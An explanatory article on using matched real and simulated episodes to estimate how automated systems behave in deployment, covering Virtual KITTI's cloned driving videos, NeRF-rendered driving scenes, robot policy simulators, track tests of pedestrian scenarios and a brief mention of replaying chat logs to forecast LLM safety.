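# Matched real and simulated scenarios as a way to estimate how AI systems behave in deployment

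## What a matched pair measures

In the testing of automated systems, a matched pair is a real episode and a simulated copy of it. The tester runs the same system in both and scores both by the same rule. An episode is any bounded stretch of behaviour that a tester can score, such as one drive of an automated car, one attempt by a robot arm to pick up a can, one conversation with a chatbot, or one session of an AI agent working through a task. The difference between the two scores shows how far the system's behaviour in simulation departed from its behaviour in reality.

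Developers test in simulation because real trials are too expensive, put people at risk, or cannot take place yet. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that an automated car kills no more often than human drivers do. Those drives would also expose other road users to the failures the testers are looking for. Robot arms are safer to test but slow, since someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. According to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials. Real use of a language model starts at release, but the developer wants to know how the model will behave before deciding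 whether to release it.

A simulator only approximates the road, the sensors or the users, so a system may behave differently in it than in use. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two errors this can cause. Tests give false confidence when the simulator is easier than reality, because failures that would occur on the road never appear. They can also raise false alarms if the simulator is harder than reality or unrealistic in some other way, and engineers then spend their time on faults of the simulator.

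### The gap of one pair and the average gap

The recorded real episode is the *seed episode*, and the copy that testers build from it is the *simulated twin*. The pair's *real-to-simulated gap* is *Y* − *S*, where *Y* is the score on the seed episode and *S* is the score on the simulated twin. The system did better in the simulation than in the real episode if the gap is negative on a score where higher is better, or positive on a score that counts misbehaviour.

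Badithela and colleagues formalize the same idea for robots. A function maps each real setup, with its objects, their positions, the lighting and the robot's starting pose, to a simulated setup, and the robot's control program (its "policy") runs in both. Their gap, like the one defined here, concerns outcomes. Much of the driving literature does not measure outcomes. Of the 235 driving studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 107 compare what the sensors or perception software register, while 34 compare safety outcomes such as collisions. Making simulated images more like real ones does not by itself show that the car will behave the same way in simulation as on the road.

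An invented example shows why pairing is useful. A delivery robot drives four routes in a real town and a simulated version of each, and each drive is scored from 0 to 100.

| Route | Real score *Y* | Simulated score *S* | Gap *Y* − *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pavement | 92 | 95 | −3 |
| Parked bicycles | 78 | 83 | −5 |
| Busy crossing | 55 | 59 | −4 |
| Rain at night | 31 | 35 | −4 |
| Average | 64 | 68 | −4 |

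The simulator overstates the robot's score by about four points. All four gaps are within a point of that, although the scores themselves range from 31 to 95. If the team had not paired the drives, it might by chance have driven the two easy routes in the real town and the two hard ones in the simulator. The real average would then be 85 and the simulated average 47, and the simulator would seem to understate the robot's score by 38 points. With the routes swapped, the real average would be 43 and the simulated average 89. With so few drives, the chance assignment of routes changes the result far more than the effect the team wants to measure.

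Let *d* be what the route's difficulty contributes to both scores, so that *Y* = *d* + *a* and *S* = *d* + *b*. Then *d* cancels in the difference, leaving *Y* − *S* = *a* − *b*. The difficulty cancels only to the extent that the simulated twin reproduces it. If simulated rain leaves the camera image sharper than real rain does, some of the difficulty never enters *S* and shows up in the gap, where a tester would want to see it.

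The reasoning predates its use on robots. *Validation of Trace-Driven Simulation Models* (Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Van Groenendaal, 1996), which discusses simulations of queues and warehouses, advises analysts to feed the recorded real inputs, such as each day's customer demand, into the simulation in historical order. It then advises them to compare like with like, such as the busiest real Saturday with the busiest simulated one.

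The gap in a single pair is weak evidence about a simulator's accuracy, because chance affects both the real and the simulated result. If a robot succeeds half the time in a given scene, both in reality and in a perfect simulator, about 50% of its pairs will still contain one success and one failure. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as Kleijnen, Cheng and Bettonvil (2000) explain in a later paper also called *Validation of Trace-Driven Simulation Models*. A simulator that overestimates the success rate by 20 points in daylight and underestimates it by 20 points at night has an average gap of zero. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids the cancellation but counts chance differences as error. In the paper's experiments on simulated queues, the plain average difference still performed well. Combined with resampling of the data,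 it rejected valid simulators no more often than intended and detected wrong ones well compared with more complicated statistics.

### Level, ranking and changed conditions

People who run matched pairs ask three different things of them, and a simulator can pass on one and fail on another.

The *level* question is whether the simulated score matches the real one, so that a robot that succeeds 70% of the time in the simulated twins also succeeds 70% of the time in the real kitchen. Research on driving simulators for human drivers calls such a match *absolute validity*. Fernandes, Macedo and Bandeira (2023), in *Beyond Basics*, define it as the absence of statistical differences between simulated and real behaviour. Small studies can meet that definition too easily, because a handful of noisy drives will rarely show a significant difference even if one exists. Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues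 (2015), in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, therefore also required the estimated size of the difference to be negligible.

Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Van Groenendaal proved that it is wrong to test a simulator by plotting simulated scores against real ones and checking whether the fitted line has slope 1 and passes through the origin. If the two sets of scores have the same mean *m*, the same variance and a correlation *r*, the fitted line has slope *r* and intercept *m*(1 − *r*). With a mean of 64 and a correlation of 0.8, the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is 12.8, so the naive test may reject a simulator with exactly the right mean and spread. They instead recommend regressing the difference between each pair's two scores on their sum and checking that the slope and intercept are both zero.

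The *ranking* question is whether simulation puts several systems in the right order. The right order is enough for a developer choosing which of five versions to keep. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) say that their simulator, SIMPLER, aims at relative performance and not at a one-to-one reproduction of real behaviour. They also propose a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation, which, unlike an ordinary rank correlation, takes into account how much the misordered systems differ in reality. When simulation orders two systems wrongly, the penalty is the difference between their real scores. The measure is the average of each system's worst penalty. Swapping robots that succeed 80% and 78% of the time gives a penalty of 0.02, while swapping robots at 80% and 40% gives a penalty of 0.40.

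Simulators often rank systems correctly even when the scores themselves are too high or too low. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), robots started from identical conditions in simulation and in reality. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher on three of them. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports cases in which simulated success rates were inaccurate but still rose and fell with the real ones during training. Even a near-perfect correlation doesn't show that simulated success rates match real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned video simulator, reached a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight robot policies, but a simulator that halved every robot's success rate could have reached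 the same correlation.

The *changed-condition* question is whether a change, such as a drug, a new tablecloth or a different instruction, has the same effect in the real and simulated settings. If it does, the simulator literature says the simulator has *relative validity*, which Fernandes and colleagues illustrate with drivers who are sober or drunk, on the road or in the simulator. If *Y*′ and *S*′ are the real and simulated scores after the change, the real effect is *Y*′ − *Y* and the simulated effect is *S*′ − *S*. The difference between these effects equals the change in the gap between real and simulated scores, so if the gap stays constant, the two effects are equal.

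Veldstra and colleagues ran such a comparison with 24 people, who each drove on a motorway and in a simulator after taking a placebo and after each of two doses of dronabinol, a form of the active compound in cannabis. They measured weaving, the spread of the car's position in its lane. Weaving on the road averaged 19.6 cm with placebo, 21.0 cm after 10 mg and 22.1 cm after 20 mg, compared with 20.3, 21.1 and 23.3 cm in the simulator. The averages were close in the two settings, but the effect of the 10 mg dose was statistically detectable only on the road, while that of the 20 mg dose was detectable in both. A researcher with only the simulator data could have concluded that 10 mg does not impair lane keeping.

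Li and colleagues found closer agreement for robots. New plain table colours lowered success by an average of 4% in reality and 2% in simulation, and new patterned tables lowered it by 25% in reality and 24% in simulation. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was also unusually sensitive to the appearance of the robot's own arm. The researchers then tested this prediction by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than that of the policy they compared it with. This is better evidence than a correlation computed afterward, because the simulated result came first.

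A simulator that gets the level right for every system and condition also gets the other two right, but a simulator can get those two right and still get the level wrong. Which errors are acceptable depends on the decision being made. For example, someone estimating how often a chatbot will deceive its users needs the level to be right.

### Rebuilding a scene and replaying a recording

There are two ways to make a twin. *Rebuilding* means constructing the scene in a simulator, including the geometry of the street or table, the objects, the light, and the starting positions. The simulator then computes everything that happens next. Virtual KITTI was built this way from real driving videos. Li and colleagues rebuilt scenes more loosely for robot arms, arguing that a scene only needs to be realistic enough for simulated and real scores to correlate.

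*Replaying* means feeding the system the recording itself, so nobody has to model the street or the user. This is an obvious choice for language models, because a conversation is already text. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations between ChatGPT and its users, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have a model write the next response. The part they keep is the *prefix*.

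A rebuilt scene can look or feel wrong from the first frame, whereas a replayed scene starts out accurate but becomes unreliable as soon as the system does something the recording does not contain.

### Open loop and closed loop

Control engineers describe this problem by distinguishing open loop from closed loop. In *open loop*, the recording plays the same way regardless of what the system does, while in *closed loop*, the system's actions change what happens next. Real episodes are always closed loop. If a car drifts left, its view of the road changes and the drivers around it respond.

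Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says they cannot measure errors that accumulate, interaction with others, or the ability to recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that an open-loop test evaluates the system only in situations that the recorded expert driver got into, not in those that the system's own driving would produce. Such a test also tends to count reasonable alternatives as errors, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the recorded driver overtook.

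Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Across seven driving systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one was not significantly correlated with closed-loop performance. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect agreement because a smaller distance is better. An open-loop score that checks a four-second plan for collisions, lane departures and progress predicted closed-loop performance far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It still misranked some systems. SafeDrive, which drives very cautiously, came third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, where slow driving loses points. The closed-loop tests were run in a simulator, so these correlations don't measure how well either kind of test predicts driving on real roads.

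Many twins are closed in one respect and open in another. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator redraws the tested car's view as it moves, while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded paths. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind will drive into it. *AETHER* (2026) reports that such replayed traffic systematically leads evaluators to blame the tested system for collisions. In a matched pair, such a crash would count as a failure in *S* and widen the gap, even though the system did nothing wrong.

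One way around the problem is to grade only the single response that follows the prefix, as Williams and colleagues do, so that no simulated user needs to answer it. They call this an approximation, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful gain from simulating further turns. The problem returns when the model uses tools while responding, because a search or file lookup must return something, and the recording contains only the results of another model's requests.

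### The missing real half

A matched pair requires a real score, *Y*, and a simulated score, *S*, from the same system, but a new system has only *S* before release. A log of a human driver or last year's chatbot can supply the situation for a simulated twin, but the score in that log is for the human or the old chatbot.

Robotics laboratories can obtain a few values of *Y* by running real trials, which is why the method is most developed there. A chatbot developer has two substitutes. The first is to measure the gap on a model already in use, by replaying its own conversations to it, and assume that the new model's gap will be similar. This assumption can fail, since Li and colleagues found that success rates differed between simulation and reality much more for some robot policies than for others. The second is to record a forecast, release the model, and then score real traffic in the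 same way, as Williams and colleagues did. This gives a true *Y*, but only after the release decision that the forecast was meant to inform.

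## How Virtual KITTI cloned five real driving videos

Software that only watches video avoids the problem of the missing real half. A program that finds cars in camera footage has no influence on the traffic, so a tester can run it on an old recording at any time and get a true *Y*, even though the recording runs in open loop. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) built the first matched pairs of this kind in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*. They rebuilt five real driving videos, which they called "seeds", as "clones" in a game engine. They then ran the same car-tracking software on each seed and its clone and compared the scores. They named the resulting dataset Virtual KITTI.

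The real videos came from KITTI, a public collection that researchers recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, Germany, mostly in sunshine. Its tracking benchmark had only 29 test videos because people had to label every car by hand, and all 29 were recorded in similar good conditions. According to NAVER LABS Europe, which later published a second version of Virtual KITTI, the idea for the dataset came in 2015 from a researcher who liked video games and wondered whether game technology could produce labelled driving data quickly and cheaply.

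### Building a clone

The five seed videos show a crowded city street, a road leading to a busy intersection, another busy intersection filmed by a stationary camera, a long forest road with difficult shadows, and a motorway. Annotators had used scans from a laser scanner on KITTI's car to record each vehicle's position, size and heading relative to the camera. A GPS receiver and a motion sensor had recorded the camera's own position and direction. Gaidon and colleagues combined these two records to calculate where each vehicle had been. Scripts then moved ready-made car models along those paths in Unity, a commercial game engine, while a virtual camera followed the path of the real one.

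The rest of the scene depended more on judgement. The researchers laid the main road along the camera's path and made small corrections by hand, for instance where the road changed width. KITTI had no position data for side roads, trees and buildings, so they placed these manually. They set the direction and strength of the sun by comparing brightness and shadows in the two videos, which took a few minutes per world. Building a whole world took about one person-day. A clone built this way is most accurate for the cars, which the software has to find, and least accurate for the background. Errors in the background can still change the score, since a misplaced tree may hide a car that was visible in the recording.

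Nobody had to label the clones by hand, because the game engine records where everything is. It renders each moment four times: as a realistic picture, a map of distances, an image with a unique flat colour for every object, and a map of how each pixel moves. The program uses these to work out a box around each car and the fraction of the car that is hidden or outside the picture. The process ran at five to eight frames per second on one desktop computer.

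The researchers also made seven variations of each clone: camera turned 15 degrees left, camera turned 15 degrees right, morning light, sunset, overcast sky, fog, and rain. They reported 35 videos and about 17,000 frames in their paper, but the frame count fits 40 videos, the five clones plus their 35 variations. The release now available, described in NAVER LABS Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset*, has 50 videos and 21,260 frames because a September 2016 update added camera turns of 30 degrees in both directions.

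### Scoring a car tracker

*Multi-object tracking* means finding every car in each frame of a video and recognising it as the same car from one frame to the next. In these tests, a detector called Fast R-CNN drew boxes around cars in single frames, and a tracker linked the boxes over time. Gaidon and colleagues tried two trackers. DP-MCF (dynamic programming min-cost flow) treats the boxes as points in a network and looks for the set of paths through it with the lowest total score. MDP, named after the Markov decision process, was trained to link boxes using 12 other real KITTI videos.

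The main score is *multi-object tracking accuracy*, or MOTA. It counts three kinds of error: cars that the tracker misses, false alarms where there is no labelled car, and identity switches, in which the tracker gives a car a new identity partway through. As *HOTA* (2020) sets out, the formula is

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / labelled cars

where each car counts once in every frame in which it has a label. If a video has 1,000 such labels and the tracker makes 100 misses, 50 false alarms and 5 identity switches, MOTA is 84.5%. The score can fall below zero, as *MOTChallenge* (2020) points out, when the errors outnumber the labels.

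MOTA does not measure how well the boxes fit. That is measured by *multi-object tracking precision* (MOTP), the average overlap between the tracker's box and the labelled box for the cars the tracker found. Another score is the share of cars that were *mostly tracked*, meaning the tracker followed them for at least 80% of their time in view. According to *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), many benchmarks have since made a newer score, HOTA, their main one because it combines how well a tracker finds cars with how well it links them from frame to frame. The detectors and trackers of 2016 are also long out of date, so the results below are useful for judging the method but don't show what current software can do.

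### Errors that offset each other

The table gives the averages over the five pairs, in percent.

| Score | DP-MCF, real | DP-MCF, clone | MDP, real | MDP, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 81.7 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| MOTP (fit of the boxes) | 85.7 | 78.9 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Mostly tracked cars | 73.9 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| Recall (labelled cars found) | 88.1 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Precision (detections that were right) | 96.2 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 |

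The average real-to-simulated gap in MOTA was −0.5 points for DP-MCF and −0.1 for MDP. No pair differed by more than 1.5 points, so the averages were not small because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Gaidon and colleagues concluded that similar causes in the real and virtual worlds are likely to have similar effects on the software.

The other scores fit that conclusion less well. On the clones, the boxes fitted worse, by 6.8 points for DP-MCF and 4.3 for MDP, and the share of mostly tracked cars was lower by 10.0 and 4.9 points respectively. Both trackers also found fewer of the labelled cars but raised fewer false alarms, and these two changes nearly cancel out in MOTA.

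On the crowded city street, MDP missed more cars in the clone than in the recording but raised fewer false alarms. Recall fell from 92.5% to 85.8%, so misses rose from 7.5 to 14.2 per 100 labelled cars. Precision rose from 91.1% to 98.7%. The number of false alarms per labelled car is recall × (1 − precision) / precision, so false alarms fell from 9.0 to 1.1 per 100 labelled cars. Misses and false alarms together fell only from 16.5 to 15.3, and MOTA rose by only one point, from 81.8% to 82.8%. A developer who worries more about missed cars than about false alarms would not regard these two videos as equally difficult.

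Gaidon and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to the human labels on the real videos. Hand-drawn boxes are usually a little larger than the car, by a margin that varies between annotators. When a car was mostly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, some annotators labelled it, while others left it out or marked the area as "don't care". The clones' automatic labels follow a fixed rule. For each video, the researchers chose how much of a car must be visible for it to count, so that these labels came as close as possible to KITTI's.

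This would also explain part of the change in precision. The team removed the "don't care" areas from the real labels before scoring, so a tracker that correctly found a half-hidden car in such an area could be marked as raising a false alarm. This penalty applies only to the real videos. The MOTA formula was the same for the real and cloned videos, but the labeling was not, so some of the measured gap may not reflect how the tracker behaves. The researchers could have checked this by having annotators label some of the cloned frames by hand, but they did not report doing so.

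### Tuning the tracker to close the gap

A tracker has adjustable settings, such as how confident the detector must be before the tracker accepts a box. Gaidon and colleagues chose these settings separately for each pair, using an automatic search, and then used the same settings on both halves. The search tried to maximize

(*Y* + *S*) − |*Y* − *S*|

where *Y* is MOTA on the real video and *S* is MOTA on its clone. They scaled the result by how far the other tracking scores differed between the halves, so that agreement on those scores counted as well.

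The expression equals twice the smaller of the two scores. If the real score is 90 and the clone's is 80, it equals 170 − 10 = 160. Raising the real score to 95 leaves it at 160, because the sum and the difference both grow by five. If other settings score 83 on the real video and 82 on the clone, the expression equals 164, so the search selects them even though the tracker scores seven points lower on the real video. The published gap would then be one point, even though the settings that work best on real video have a gap of ten.

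The reported gaps of 0.5 and 0.1 points are not held-out measurements, because the search for tracker settings favored small gaps on these same videos. A confidence interval computed from the five gaps would account for chance differences between videos, but not for this selection. It would have been better to tune the trackers on other real KITTI videos, then run them on the five pairs with the settings fixed.

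The result is still informative despite the tuning, because a few settings could hardly have produced close scores on all five videos, with two differently designed trackers, if the clones had looked nothing like the recordings. The experiment supports the claim that workable settings exist under which the scores agree. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) repeated it with a newer detector and likewise reported that, for every pair, there exists a set of DP-MCF parameters that makes the two MOTA scores high and similar. Neither experiment shows how far a finished tracker's score on a clone will be from its score on the road with the settings it already has, which is what someone with such a tracker wants to know.

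Their repetition also shows how much tuning can move the scores. They tuned DP-MCF once against the old clones and once against new ones. Its average MOTA on the same real videos was 90.1% with the first tuning and 91.5% with the second, a larger difference than either average gap. On the real forest video, the change in settings alone raised the share of mostly tracked cars from 47.1% to 88.2%.

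### Virtual KITTI 2 and tests without tuning

Virtual KITTI 2 uses the same five scenes. Cabon and colleagues moved them to a newer version of Unity with better lighting and materials, and left the geometry and the paths of the cars unchanged. They added a second camera about 53 centimetres to the right of the first, which allows tests of software that judges distance from two views. They also extended the automatic labels for motion. After tuning, the average MOTA gap for DP-MCF was zero with the old clones and 0.3 points with the new ones.

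Results from the new version suggest that inconsistent labels don't fully explain why the boxes fitted worse on the clones. Between the two rounds of tuning, MOTP on the clones rose from 80.1% to 82.6%, while on the real videos it barely changed, from 90.7% to 90.6%. About a quarter of the gap between clones and real videos disappeared when the graphics improved, even though the cars' positions and true outlines stayed the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because the settings also changed.

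Cabon and colleagues also ran several programs that other researchers had trained, without adjusting them to the pairs. These are better tests of the gap, and the agreement was much less even. GANet, which estimates distance from the two camera views, had an average error of 1.52 pixels on the real videos and 1.11 on the clones, about a quarter lower. Its error rate, the share of points where the estimate is off by more than a pixel, averaged 0.161 on the real videos and 0.160 on the clones. These averages nearly match because differences in individual videos cancelled out. The clone's error rate was 0.080 lower than the recording's on the motorway and 0.050 higher in the forest.

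SfmLearner estimates both distance and camera movement from a single camera. The researchers tested its distance estimates on two scenes, with mixed results. On the crowded city street, its relative error was 0.187 on the recording and 0.201 on the new clone. On the road leading to the intersection, it was 0.108 on the recording, 0.157 on the old clone and 0.226 on the new one. The clone with better graphics therefore matched the recording's result less closely there. SfmLearner's estimates of camera movement were almost as accurate on the new clones as on the recordings in four of the five scenes. NAVER LABS Europe summarized the SfmLearner results as similar to those on real video, which is fair for camera movement but not for distance on the road leading to the intersection.

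The paper also reports that Adapnet++, a program that assigns each pixel to a category such as road or building, scored 58.07 on 200 real KITTI images and averaged 58.22 across the five clones. This is not a matched comparison because, as Cabon and colleagues explain, the 200 images do not come from the cloned videos. Scores on the individual clones ranged from 29.7 to 75.5, so choosing five other streets could easily have given a different average.

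Researchers have used the clones for training at least as much as for testing. In the original experiments, Gaidon and colleagues found that training the detector on the clones and then on the real videos raised DP-MCF's MOTA on seven other real videos to 76.7%, from 71.9% with the real videos alone. MDP gained only 0.6 points. For both trackers, training on clones alone was worse than training on real videos alone. Cabon and colleagues found the same with their newer detector. Training on the five real videos gave 83.9%, compared with 60.6% for the old clones and 71.5% for the new ones. Although the old clones had shown no average MOTA gap after tuning, they differed enough from real video that training a detector on them lowered the result by 23 points.

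### Simulated fog and rain

Gaidon and colleagues wanted the clones mainly to test trackers in conditions that KITTI did not contain. Fog cut MOTA by 45.2 points for DP-MCF and 57.4 for MDP, and rain cut it by 7.8 and 12.0. In fog, the trackers mostly missed cars, so recall fell by 43.3 and 53.9 points while precision hardly changed. MDP had led by 3.8 points on the clear clones, but in fog it scored 28.6%, below DP-MCF's 37.0%. The researchers took this reversal as a sign that MDP had adapted too closely to the sunny videos it was trained on.

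The Virtual KITTI paper argued that because the gap between real and virtual worlds was small, the virtual worlds could measure the effect of weather with all other things equal. The clear and foggy clones had the same cars, streets and camera path, so the drop of 45.2 points is a sound measurement of what this simulated fog did to this tracker. Whether real fog would do the same is a changed-condition question, and Virtual KITTI supplies only three of the four scores needed to answer it. The real score after the change, *Y*′, is missing because nobody had driven the KITTI car down the same streets in fog.

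A good match between *Y* and *S* does not show that the simulated fog and rain are accurate. The clear pair tests the car models, the street and the sunlight. The fog comes from a separate formula that is switched off in the clear clone, so even a large error in it would not change the clear scores. The rain is a simple effect of falling particles that leaves out how drops on a camera bend light, which may well be the worst part of the problem on a real car.

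Cabon and colleagues implemented the weather differently in Virtual KITTI 2. With the same detector and DP-MCF, rain lowered the tracking score by 29.8 points on the old clones and 16.5 on the new ones. Fog lowered it by 72.8 and 79.6 points, and sunset by 7.5 and 2.5. Both sets of clones had matched the real sunny videos to within 0.3 points on average, but their estimates of rain's effect differed by 13 points. Some of that gap may come from the separate tuning. Cabon and colleagues call the two versions hard to compare because the weather effects differ so much. That difference also makes it hard to use either number as a forecast, since at most one of them can be right for any particular downpour.

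A laboratory experiment has paired real and simulated fog more strictly. For *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a glass chamber one and a half metres long, put a standard colour chart inside, and made a virtual copy of the chamber. After checking that real and simulated pictures agreed in clear air, they filled the chamber with mist, measured its density with a laser as it thinned out, and simulated each measured density. Their own simulation, which follows light through the fog and then through the lens and sensor, reproduced the trend in the real colours as the fog thickened, while pictures simulated with the standard scattering formula did not. The clear-air comparison alone could not have revealed this difference. However, the experiment used a small, dark chamber and a colour chart rather than a traffic scene.

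Xie and colleagues also say that the foggy images in Virtual KITTI 2 often lack realism and vary little in density. As a check, they trained fog-removal programs on different synthetic datasets and tested them on real fog. A standard detector scored 68.9% on real foggy images from Zurich when the program that cleaned them had been trained on Virtual KITTI, and 71.5% when it had been trained on their own synthetic fog. The difference is modest, and the datasets also differ in their scenes. Like *SynFog*, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that training on synthetic fog alone was not enough to close the gap to real fog.

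### Real streets in good and bad weather

The missing *Y*′ has to come from driving the same road twice. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded Swiss streets in fog, rain, snow or at night, then drove each route again in clear daylight. A program matched the two GPS tracks to pair every bad-weather frame with a clear frame from nearly the same spot. The dataset has 4,006 bad-weather images labeled pixel by pixel, split almost evenly among the four conditions. The annotators used the clear frame to work out what was hidden in the bad-weather image, such as where the road ended under snow.

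Both episodes in these pairs are real, and they match only approximately. GPS brings the camera back to about the same place, but the traffic on the second drive is different. In a clone, by contrast, every car is in the right position and only the weather is artificial.

Researchers could not use the first version of ACDC to measure the effect of weather within its pairs, because only the bad-weather images had labels, as *BTSeg* (2023) also notes. Sakaridis and colleagues instead took a clear-weather score from Cityscapes, a separate collection of clear-weather street images, where HRNet, a network for labelling pixels, reaches 80.4%. After training on Cityscapes alone, HRNet scored 44.8% in ACDC's rain and 38.4% in its fog. Some of the 42-point drop in fog may come from the different streets and camera, and labels for the clear images would have removed most of that uncertainty. Researchers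 still use ACDC mainly to test whether software trained in clear weather can adapt to bad weather, as in *ICM* (2026).

In *How Hard Is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem for laser scanners, using a dataset that pairs clear and snowy driving. They argue that a fair measurement needs enough labelled data from both kinds of weather, ideally from the same driving environment. They object that synthetic weather often lacks realism and adds a difference of its own, which mixes with the effect of the snow. To measure that added difference, a team could clone a clear drive from such a dataset, add simulated snow to the clone, and score the same software on the real and cloned drives in both kinds of weather.

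## Paired runs of vehicles and robots

Building each Virtual KITTI scene took about a person-day, and the software under test only processed the video. Researchers have since begun to compute most of a scene's simulated copy from recorded camera images and laser scans. They also let a car or a robot arm act inside the copy, so the real and simulated episodes can end differently.

### Scenes reconstructed from driving logs

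Many of these reconstructions use a *neural radiance field*, or NeRF, a neural network trained on photographs of one scene taken from known positions. The network computes the colour along each line of sight from any new camera position, so it can render views that nobody photographed. In driving research, the photographs come from the log of a single drive, which supplies the background as well as the cars, so nobody has to place trees by hand. But the method introduces new kinds of error. Renderings can blur or smear, and NeuRAD, a leading method for driving scenes in 2024, treats every moving object as rigid, an assumption that fits cars better than pedestrians.

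Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how such errors affect perception software. They took 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, leaving out night and heavy rain because no rendering method for driving could yet handle lens flare and spray. They trained NeuRAD on some of the images from each drive, then used it to render the held-back images from the same camera positions, pairing each real photograph with its rendering. Three 3D object detectors processed both images in each pair, as did MapTRv2, a program that draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings. The score is *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms.

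| Program | mAP, real | mAP, rendered | Relative loss | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16.3% | 71.8 |

The three detectors received identical renderings, but one lost more than half its score and another lost about a quarter. The gap between real and simulated performance therefore depends on both the simulator and the system, and a developer who has measured it for one detector knows little about the gap for another. MapTRv2's score on real images is inflated because its training and test streets overlap in the standard data split. Without the overlap, it scored 26.6 on real images, but its relative loss on simulated images was similar, at 12.8%.

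*Detection agreement*, in the last column, can show differences that mAP may not show. For example, if a detector finds eight of ten cars in both a photograph and its rendering but misses a different two each time, the two mAP scores could be equal. Lindström and colleagues therefore scored the two sets of detections against each other. For the object detectors, they used the nuScenes detection score, which gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects found. They computed it once with the detections from the real images as the correct answers and once with those from the renderings, counting two detections as the same object if they lay within two metres of each other. Detection agreement is the average of the two results. It doesn't use human labels, so it measures consistency rather than correctness, and missing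 the same pedestrian in both images does not lower it.

The researchers then tried to narrow the gap by changing the detectors instead of the renderings. They continued training each detector with some NeRF renderings mixed in, or with real photographs that another network had altered to look like NeRF output. FCOS3D's loss fell from 58.1% to 27.0% with the renderings and 23.9% with the altered photographs. PETR's fell from 47.7% to 24.1% and 32.4%, and BEVFormer's from 24.2% to 17.4% and 14.1%. PETR's accuracy on real images suffered the most, with its mAP dropping from 38.6 to 35.1 and 31.4. Such fine-tuning is legitimate only if the tuned detector will go into the car, because otherwise the simulation tests a different detector from the one the car uses.

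All these pairs lie on the path the recording car took. A simulated car that steers itself will leave that path, and then the renderings have no real counterpart. To imitate this, Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual cameras sideways and compared the detections with those from the original photographs, after correcting for the shift. BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4 with no shift to 68.3 at one metre and 59.5 at two. Part of that drop may come from the changed view, since a sideways move can hide one car behind another, and the researchers say they cannot fully separate this effect from poor rendering.

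### Simulated test cases on a real track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated episodes first and then reproduced them in reality, the reverse of the order in most paired tests. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, with lasers and cameras and built a simulated street from the scans. Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from Baidu, controlled both the simulated car and a real Lincoln sedan.

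In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The versions differ only in how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which the researchers counted as unsafe. They picked seven versions for the track, of which two were unsafe in simulation, three marginally safe and two clearly safe. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Setup took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

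The team made 23 track runs. Of the 8 runs of versions that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were also unsafe on the track (62.5%), and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of versions that were safe or marginal in simulation, 14 were safe on the track (93.3%). In total, the simulator predicted 8 unsafe runs and the track produced 6, a slight overestimate that reflects three false alarms and one missed danger. These rates do not measure how often the car would endanger a pedestrian in ordinary turns, because the researchers chose extreme cases.

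The distances between car and pedestrian matched less well. In one marginal version, the closest approach was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in one of its track runs. Some of the mismatch came from the equipment. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ran out, so its timing differed from the simulation, and results also varied widely between repeated runs.

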